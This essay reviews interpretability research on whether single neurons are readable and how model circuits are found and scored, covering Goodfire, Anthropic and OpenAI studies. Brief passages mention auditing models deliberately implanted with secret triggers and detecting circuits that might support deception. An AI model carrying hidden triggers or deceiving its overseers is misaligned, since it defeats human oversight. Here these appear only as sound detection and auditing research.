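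He also changed the architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. He kept the model size and training data the same but added improvements that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces a network to combine unrelated things, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret. Instead, he reports, their neurons covered broader concepts. A small version might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

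This is the best evidence in the essay against superposition as a general explanation, at least for image networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* got a different result with AlexNet, an early image classifier. It compared the network's neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and found that the components captured more of what the network does and were easier for people to understand. AlexNet predates the improvements that Cammarata added, so both results could be right. If they are, the readability of neurons depends on the architecture, and results from image networks can't settle the question for language models.

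### The two poles of a gated neuron

Counting the meanings of a neuron is harder in current language models because their neurons are gated. The activation, SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), scales the neuron's fixed output vector, here called w. The signs of the gate reading g·x and the input reading u·x give four cases:

| g·x | u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Activation | Effect on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.93 | 7.86 | Adds w strongly |
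| 4 | −2 | 3.93 | −7.86 | Subtracts w strongly |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 | Subtracts w weakly |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 | Adds w weakly |

A neuron's positive and negative activations are its two poles. If a neuron adds w in texts about courts and subtracts it in texts about cooking, each pole has one meaning, but the neuron has two if those meanings are unrelated. Separating the poles is reasonable, since anyone who inspects the activation can see its sign, but the percentage of readable poles is then not the percentage of neurons with a single meaning.

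The last row of the table is a double negative: the gate reading and the input reading are both below zero, so the activation is positive. Such activations tend to be small because SiLU never falls below about −0.28. To match the 7.86 in the first row, a double negative would need an input reading of about −28. The activation also shrinks toward zero when the gate reading is strongly negative, since SiLU(−5) is only −0.03.

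Describing what makes a neuron fire is harder because its activation is also positive when its gate and its other input are both negative. A neuron might add a lot of w when its gate detects legal language, and a little of the same w when both inputs are negative in text unrelated to law. Both activations are positive, but the description "legal language" fits only the strong one.

### What the 90% counts

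In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, including many that also have minor offshoots close to that job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for much larger models, including Kimi K3. By comparison, he says, the OpenAI project counted about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

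Better tools and better models may explain much of the difference, but the audits also counted weaker activations. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer model, the rater who gave the median neuron a score of 0 looked at examples from the whole range of activation, not only the strongest. Cammarata acknowledges that his figure depends on how far down the range one goes. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says that weak activations like these mostly add related things rather than make a neuron incoherent.

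His figure also depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to "the Titanic, and more weakly other voyages and the technology of the time" could have one job with offshoots or three separate jobs. A better tool sometimes finds a connection that an earlier one missed. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs until Cammarata noticed that it often fired when the next word was "boat", which the tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. In the small samples he has examined more closely, he estimates that about 97% of strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures.

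*NeuronScope* (2026), a method for describing neurons, takes the opposite view, that many neurons respond to several distinct and often unrelated patterns. It blames vague descriptions on earlier methods that allowed only one description per neuron. The disagreement is partly about words, since a neuron with four descriptions in one system might have one function and three offshoots in another. Cammarata thinks little depends on a single score, and says he kept one because early readers of the essay felt lost without it. His caution is fair, but the 90% figure has become the essay's most widely quoted result, and nobody can check it without a fixed rule for counting.

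Several well-known researchers were unconvinced by the essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

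Potts responded to the essay before Goodfire published its technical paper, and "hunch" is close to Cammarata's own "working hypothesis". Hilton's figure is compatible with the 90%. Someone could have an accurate label for nearly every neuron in a model without knowing how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata himself told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

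### Switching off the weak activations

If weak activations had little effect on the model, it would matter less whether anyone could interpret them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a 2026 Goodfire paper by Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues, tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model in which the experts chosen for a token together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations for each token in each layer, and setting the other 92.2% to zero, raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

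If the loss was 2, for example, it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. This change is small, but loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens require no reasoning. If the whole increase fell on one token in fifty, the loss on those tokens would rise by 2.9, and the correct token would become about 18 times less likely. This possibility is worth taking seriously because, in the earlier experiments on deleting layers, arithmetic got worse well before general knowledge did.

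Tigges and colleagues describe restoring the pruned model's reasoning with double-negative activations, which implies that pruning by strength alone had damaged it. Because SiLU limits the size of double negatives, a rule that keeps only the strongest activations would discard most of them. This complicates the sparsity result. Most weak activations may be dispensable, but those required for reasoning would be among the hardest to describe, since they occur when the neuron's gate hasn't detected its usual pattern.

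### Does the sparsity hold in other models?

The 2.9% came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran the experiment in reverse on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. It fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and found the smallest share of neurons needed to stay within that limit. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%.

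The number of neurons rose nevertheless, because the total grew faster than the share fell:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For explaining everything a model does with a single token, the number of neurons matters more than their share of the total, and 286,000 labelled neurons would not make a usable explanation. However, the comparison somewhat disadvantages large models. They generally have a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase is smaller in absolute terms. For example, it would be 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3, but 0.058 for a large model with a loss of 2. A particular behaviour may also depend on far fewer neurons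 than good prediction in general does.

The study doesn't test whether the neurons have readable meanings, so all 286,000 could still have one clear function each. The study's title therefore overstates its results, which count against only one part of Goodfire's case, the claim that sparsity makes a model manageable.

Inneratom-ai also question the figure for Goodfire's own model. Besides the experts that the router chooses, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. Counting its neurons raises the share they kept from 7.8% to about 18%. If the shared expert has 512 neurons, as each chosen expert does, the calculation is (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512). When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the budget. That is still sparser than any of the Gemma models, but less striking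 than the original 7.8%.

They also object that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends one expert only computer code, every neuron in that expert will seem to be about code, whatever it would do with other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked unusually selective on the tokens the router had sent them. But they looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens.

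They haven't run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed. The objection also matters less to someone monitoring a working model, because its neurons receive only what the router sends them. A router can't explain the result of Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, because that model has no experts. He says models with and without experts look roughly similar.

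### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues describe three ways neurons could have been the wrong unit. Single neurons might rarely have a role of their own, they might take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers, or their activations might be hard to describe precisely enough to predict. The sparsity test addresses the first possibility. Across the range of inputs, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later neurons used its output, then grouped activations with similar connections into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one whose effect far outweighed the others.

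Grouping activations by function avoids some arguments about whether two topics are related, because a neuron that later neurons use in the same way on both topics has one function. But a researcher still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. One neuron in their appendix, for example, detects Colorado and, in rare cases, tornadoes. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "ado", and Colorado has tornadoes, so one could call the tornado meaning an offshoot of the first or an unrelated second meaning.

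AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. To test whether the descriptions predict activations, a judge model used them to tell passages in which a neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is much better than OpenAI's result in 2023, but random text is an easy comparison. Almost any description that mentions Colorado will separate texts about Denver from a recipe or a football report, while separating them from texts about Utah would be a harder test.

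A description that scores well on such a test could also produce mostly false alarms when used to detect a neuron that rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge is right 95% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which it fires and wrongly flag 495 of the others. The neuron would fire in only about one in six of the flagged passages.

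A more demanding test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and measured how much of the damage the simulated activations could repair. The simulated activations repaired 73% of what was repairable. For example, if switching off a neuron raised the loss by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that was repairable, the simulation would repair about 0.0058. The test is valuable because it checks how strong each activation is and how it affects the model, and because a vague description would fail it. However, it covers only strong activations. According to the paper, neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, where the descriptions are also most precise.

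The agents could also use what they had learned to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that a description has identified something that activates the neuron, but it doesn't rule out a second meaning, since a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would still respond strongly to a page full of cats.

All of these results depend on the texts used in the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) praises the work but points out that people want interpretability mainly for when a model does something unexpected. A person can often guess what a model will do with an ordinary document just by reading it. A description of a neuron becomes useful when it predicts something that the prompt alone doesn't reveal.

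### What a neuron writes

Most descriptions of a neuron start from the texts that activate it, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what the neuron adds to the residual stream. They used the J-lens to read neurons' output vectors as words, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The study comes from Anthropic, whose earlier work helped persuade the field to abandon neurons. Its method differs from the one Goodfire used.

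One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, which promotes the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible when judged by its inputs, but its output has the same effect in both cases. The existing automated description of what activates it doesn't mention "John". Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes the name by subtracting its output vector. Someone who studied only its positive activations would miss this.

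Shone and Dunlap tested three common objections to interpreting single neurons. One is that a neuron mixes unrelated concepts, but they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. Another is that a concept's representation changes from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which fits the earlier finding that models tolerate some reordering of their middle layers.

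The remaining objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. The study's results partly support this, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact about the fourth Gospel, for instance, might depend on neurons for scripture, apostles and the name John. A fact spread over many neurons can therefore still be readable, though not from any one of them.

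The 1% figure depends on what the J-lens can detect. If a neuron wrote two concepts and only one had a single-token name, the lens might show only that one. "John" is also ambiguous. Someone following the model's reasoning would want to know whether "John" refers to a program or an evangelist, and they would have to look at the other neurons active at the same time to find out.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using their descriptions, J-lens readouts and the examples that activated them most strongly. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAE features had also done worse than trained probes on a similar task. For steering,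 neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by giving them a secret trigger. Neurons, unlike SAEs, need no extra training, so they are useful even where they only match a trained method.

### Superposition somewhere else

Even if neurons are mostly readable, models may still use superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that superposition and polysemanticity (a neuron having several meanings) are separate ideas, and that either can occur without the other. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical well-trained model uses something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons.

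She gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, the stream needs compression much more, correcting the errors from this interference is probably not worthwhile, and a method called VPD finds fewer active subcomponents in a model's MLPs than there are neurons.

Compression is necessary because every layer writes to the same stream. In a deep model, the neurons that have written to it can outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one, so their output vectors can't all be perpendicular. The neurons of a single layer don't have this shortage of dimensions. The toy network that stored five features in two dimensions is also more like the stream than like an MLP, because no nonlinearity acts on the two stored numbers.

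In the same toy network, an active feature caused interference by producing false signals in its neighbours, and a threshold removed them. A neuron that reads from a crowded stream has to reject such signals too. If its activation also represented several features, it would add new errors to those from reading the stream, and later layers would have to separate them all. A model could perhaps correct the errors, but this would use up neurons.

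The argument from VPD, also from Goodfire, is weaker. VPD breaks a model's weights into subcomponents, and one might expect it to find more subcomponents than neurons if the MLPs held more features than neurons. But a method can miss rare features, as SAEs did on artificial data whose features were known.

Linsefors's view would reconcile much of the evidence. SAEs and lenses would still be useful for the residual stream, while researchers could study the MLPs neuron by neuron. It also suggests why weak activations look disorderly. Even a neuron that reads only one feature would respond slightly to unrelated things if it didn't filter out all the interference. Researchers could test this by checking whether a neuron's weak, unrelated activations come from features whose directions overlap with the one it reads.

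### What would settle the question

A convincing test would use one collection of texts to write the descriptions and another to evaluate them, because in BERT, questions, encyclopedia articles and novels each suggested a different meaning for the same unit. Testingthewaters lists several kinds of text that would be hard to predict: sequences with a new rule that the model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The comparison passages should include near misses as well as random text. A result still close to 95% under those conditions would be very strong evidence that neurons are readable.

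The tests also need to include weak activations. Researchers could score descriptions separately for strong, middling and weak activations, and measure how pruning affects performance on multi-step problems as well as average loss. If weak activations are unreadable but unnecessary, Goodfire's case would still hold. But if reasoning depends on them, a description that covers only the strongest few per cent of activations will leave out part of that reasoning.

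Neurons should then have to outperform random directions on the same tests. In BERT, annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute. The headline figures should be judged by the gap between neurons and such a baseline. A detection accuracy of 95% would mean a great deal if random directions scored 60%, but very little if they scored 93%.

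Finally, people without a stake in the result should repeat the count of meanings. They should choose neurons at random, decide beforehand what counts as one meaning, and rate neurons and random directions without knowing which is which. Inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study of the 90% claim. To make the result comparable with Cammarata's, they will have to count poles and report how the percentage changes as they include weaker activations.

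## How is a circuit found and scored?

A circuit is meant to show how a model's neurons and other parts work together. It is a graph C = (V, E) whose nodes V are units of the model and whose edges E connect earlier units to later ones. Each edge is weighted by how strongly the earlier unit influences the later one. Arora and colleagues count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, and they allow nodes and edges to differ from prompt to prompt. In a circuit for the Dallas question, one node might be a unit that is active for Texas at the position of "Dallas", with an edge to a unit that promotes "Austin" at the last position.

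The definition doesn't specify what counts as a unit. Researchers have used at least five kinds:

| Unit | What one node is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head or whole MLP | A large built-in part of a layer | One node may do many jobs |
| Neuron | One hidden unit of an MLP | There are very many, and attention needs separate treatment |
| SAE feature | A direction from a learned dictionary | The dictionary doesn't fully reconstruct the activations |
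| Transcoder feature | A unit of a second network that imitates an MLP | The second network may work differently from the MLP |
| Weight component | A simple piece of a weight matrix | Finding the pieces is costly |

The choice of nodes can greatly change a circuit's size. Arora and colleagues looked for the circuits that Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose between singular and plural verbs. The circuits were about 100 times smaller when the nodes were the MLPs' neurons than when the nodes were the individual numbers in the MLPs' output vectors. A circuit's size therefore means little unless we know what its nodes are.

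### Patching by hand

The two-head circuit that continues "Mr D" with "urs" is called an induction circuit, and the later head is called an induction head. As a graph, the circuit has two nodes and one essential edge, from the earlier head to the later one. A one-layer model can't contain this circuit because the later head needs the earlier head's output. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 in a two-layer model without MLPs, which was simple enough to trace the mechanism through the weights.

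In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced a larger circuit in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. The task, indirect object identification, uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) calls it one of the most studied tasks in the field. Wang's team worked backwards from the output, using patching to find the heads that directly affected the scores of the two names, then the heads that affected those heads, and so on.

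The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this information to the last position, where they steer later heads away from "John". The later heads, called name movers, attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. With everything else ablated, the circuit reached about 87% of the full model's average logit difference of 3.56.

Two of the groups make the circuit harder to understand. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. Backup name movers have little effect until someone ablates the ordinary name movers, and then they take over much of their function. Patching one part at a time can therefore give a misleading ranking. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) measured an effect of only 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for their backups.

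Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare this to a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Removing her throw wouldn't change the outcome, because Billy's rock would break the bottle instead. Her throw does make a difference if we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hits. They similarly hold some later heads in the model at their original values so that those heads can't compensate. The name movers then scored higher, at 1.16 against 0.60.

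### Faithfulness and completeness

To score a circuit, researchers usually run the model once with only the circuit intact and once with only the circuit ablated. Let m(M) be the average score of the full model on some measure, such as the logit difference. Let m(C) be the score when every unit outside the circuit is fixed at its average activation, m(rest) the score when every unit inside the circuit is fixed in that way, and m(∅) the score when all units are. Then

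faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5, the circuit alone 3.3, and the rest without the circuit 1.2. Then

faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80

completeness = (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.7 / 3.5 = 0.20

The ideal values are 1 and 0. A low completeness score is better, despite the name, because it means that little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

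Both scores are necessary. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, can do a task without the other. A circuit that contains only A has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because B still does the whole task after A is removed. If the task instead needs both heads, a circuit that contains only A has a perfect completeness of 0 but a faithfulness of 0. The circuit's size also matters, because the entire model always has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

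The scores also depend on the texts used to compute the average activations. Wang and colleagues averaged over similar sentences with other names, so the ablated heads still carried information about the sentence's form, and the circuit only had to account for the choice between the names. Averaging over general text would have removed that information too, and the circuit would have had to supply it.

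### Automated search

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a method from 2023, automates much of the manual search. As *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes it, ACDC starts with the full graph and tries removing one edge after another. If the score stays within a chosen tolerance, the edge stays out, and the edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

ACDC is slow because it tests the edges one by one. Its result can also depend on the order of the tests. If heads A and B can replace each other, the search may discard whichever it tries first and then keep the other because the model now needs it. As *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out, ACDC only locates the parts, and a person still has to work out what they do.

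### Estimating effects from gradients

Researchers can avoid testing every unit by using gradients. The gradient of m with respect to an activation is the rate at which m changes as the activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the procedure that also computes gradients during training, gives this rate for every unit at once. The estimated effect of patching a unit is

attribution = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

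Edge attribution patching applies the same idea to edges. It treats the model as if it were linear between the two activations, an approximation that can be badly wrong. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that on one task, these estimates explained only about 27% of the variance in the true effects of patching. The method still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, because a good ranking is enough to choose the most important edges, even if the estimated sizes of their effects are inaccurate.

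The estimate fails when an activation's effect has levelled off. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Suppose m is 0 until the activation reaches 0.58, rises steadily to 1 as the activation reaches 0.63, and then stays at 1. Patching the unit changes m by 1, but the gradient at the clean activation is 0, so the estimated effect is 0.

Integrated gradients try to fix this by averaging the gradient over points between the two activations:

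attribution = (clean − corrupted) × average gradient along the way

With infinitely many points, the estimate in this example would be exactly 1. Researchers use only a few points because each needs its own backward pass. With ten points, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, only the one at 0.6 falls on the steep stretch. The gradient there is 20, so the average is 2, twice the true effect. If the steep stretch ran from 0.52 to 0.57 instead, no point would fall on it and the estimate would be 0.

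This is one reason integrated gradients are noisy. A deep model has many nonlinearities, and a small shift in any of them can move a steep stretch onto or off a sampled point. Arora and colleagues got smaller circuits with RelP, which needs only one backward pass.

Edge pruning instead learns which edges to keep. It gives every edge an adjustable strength between 0 and 1, then uses gradient descent to weaken as many edges as possible without hurting performance. In GPT-2, it found circuits that were as faithful as those from ACDC or edge attribution patching, with fewer than half as many edges.

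### Which method is best?

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, released in 2025, compares methods on the same tasks, including indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and grade-school science questions. It uses four models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. A method usually ranks a model's parts by importance. The benchmark keeps a fraction of the parts, from 0.1% upward, and replaces the other parts' activations with activations from a prompt that has a different answer. It then plots faithfulness against circuit size.

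Two numbers summarise the curve. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under it, so higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding parts that help the model do well, and CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, including its mistakes. CMD is therefore more relevant to understanding a model's reasoning.

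By that measure, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was already strong in 2025. One version had distances between 0.00 and 0.22 across the models and tasks, compared with about 0.7 for random choices. Three teams then entered a shared task based on the benchmark. One combined several methods and raised CPR for GPT-2 on indirect object identification from 1.85 to 2.43. Another discarded edges that seemed helpful in one sample of prompts and harmful in the next, and got especially good CMD scores.

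A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits, averaged over sizes, produced far larger logit differences than the full model. The same combined method had a CMD of 0.03. No single curve can average 2.43 and stay that close to 1, so the two scores must come from different sets of circuits. A circuit can easily outscore its model on this task by leaving out heads that lower the score of the correct name, such as the negative name movers, but it then omits part of what the model does.

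In September 2026, *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) led the official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method trains an importance score for every part. Each training step chooses a circuit size at random, keeps roughly that many of the highest-scoring parts, patches the others, and adjusts the scores to improve the output. One training run therefore ranks the parts for circuits of every size, with each circuit nested inside the next larger one.

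They also point out two flaws in CPR. Logit differences have no upper limit, so a very high score at one size can hide poor ones at others. The area also depends mostly on large circuits, since those with 50% to 100% of the parts take up half the width of the graph. If faithfulness stays at 0 up to the halfway point and then rises steadily to 1, the area is 0.25, about what a random ranking gets. A simple gradient method applied to whole nodes did little better, scoring between 0.26 and 0.30 on indirect object identification in all four models.

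In October Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the leader, Matryoshka, with JuntaLearner, a method that patches whole sets of parts together so that backups can't hide each other's effects. On the benchmark's public test data, a single untuned run of JuntaLearner had a better CMD than the published Matryoshka circuits. Its circuits also did better on "kill", the share of the behaviour that disappears when the circuit is patched (in effect 1 minus completeness), and on "net", which is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. A circuit that includes heads needed for all language would get a high kill score and a low net score.

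Matryoshka Attribution therefore has the best official score, but there is a stronger case for JuntaLearner when the aim is to reproduce what the model does. Neither result shows whether a person could understand the circuits.

### Training models to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the model instead of the search method. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many units.

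The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that still performed well when all other nodes were fixed at their averages over the training data. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Ablating a circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance.

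One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and each edge is a weight in the model. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

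Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head uses a high average to detect a list within a list. If this is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists, because the average falls as the list grows. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 200 tokens they give only 0.01. The full model failed on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also made the sparse model close two lists instead of one by putting unmatched brackets in a comment. These results are better evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the explanation predicted mistakes that nobody had used to find the circuit.

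Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

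A sparse model might still help to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside a small dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the signal for double quotation marks in a sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that single weights often have a readable role in sparse models, far more so than in dense ones.

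### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition keeps the trained model and looks for a better way to divide its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied Goodfire's method, VPD, to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder:

W = u(1)v(1)ᵀ + u(2)v(2)ᵀ + … + remainder

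Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how much of one direction v is in its input and writes that amount of another direction u. A second network estimates which subcomponents are necessary at each token. Training reduces the number estimated to be necessary, while requiring that the model's output stay nearly the same when the others are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination. There are too many combinations to test, so training uses an adversarial search for the most damaging ones.

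The strict requirement matters because subcomponents can cancel each other out. Suppose one raises the logit of "his" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so an ordinary search for a small circuit would leave both out. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 5, which shows that both are active.

In the 67-million-parameter model, VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token position. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to "and", "or" and "but". In the attention layer that the researchers examined most closely, none of the subcomponents that determine where to attend was confined to a single head. If larger models are similar, a circuit whose nodes are whole heads, like the one for indirect object identification, may not match the model's actual mechanisms.

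The team also traced how the model continues "The princess lost" with "her". An ordinary search found a circuit of six subcomponents that formed two sensible pathways. One carried information about female gender from "princess" to the next position, and the other responded to "lost" by promoting pronouns. On its own, this circuit gave "her" a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model.

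But when the adversarial search chose how strongly to run all the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. In the same test, a 150-subcomponent circuit found under the strict requirement kept the probability at 0.443. The six subcomponents were enough to produce "her", but they did not include the ones that suppress competing words. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much earlier circuit research has this problem.

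The adversarial test may be too harsh, since it uses combinations of partly disabled weights that never occur in normal operation. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough adversary can exploit meaningless noise, and they don't know how much robustness to require. Their own decomposition withstands only a limited adversarial search. Even without an adversary, the decomposition loses much of the model's ability. With each subcomponent scaled by its estimated importance, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 9.4% of its training.

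As a further test, the researchers edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", writing ":o" instead of ":)", for example. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them.

VPD favours subcomponents that matter for only a few tokens. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter raised the concern that this may suit reasoning poorly, because the circuits most worth finding, such as any that support deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. The method's detailed case studies so far cover grammar and punctuation in a small model, where this concern is hard to test.

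## What have circuits of learned features shown about reasoning?

The best-known circuits for reasoning come from attribution graphs, a method that Anthropic published in March 2025 (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*). An attribution graph maps how a model arrived at one token on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features learned by a second network, and each edge gives the size of one node's contribution to another. Lindsey and colleagues use the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, including how it answers the question about Dallas.

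### Building the graph

SAE features are hard to use as nodes in a circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that each feature typically combines a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, which makes it hard to work out how one feature affects another through an MLP. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole MLP. It computes features from the MLP's input and uses them to predict the MLP's output.

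Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W(enc, ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W(dec, 1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W(dec, ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training balances accuracy against sparsity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%.

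The graphs are shorter when features can write to many layers. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, an ordinary transcoder for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal layer by layer, the graph doesn't show it.

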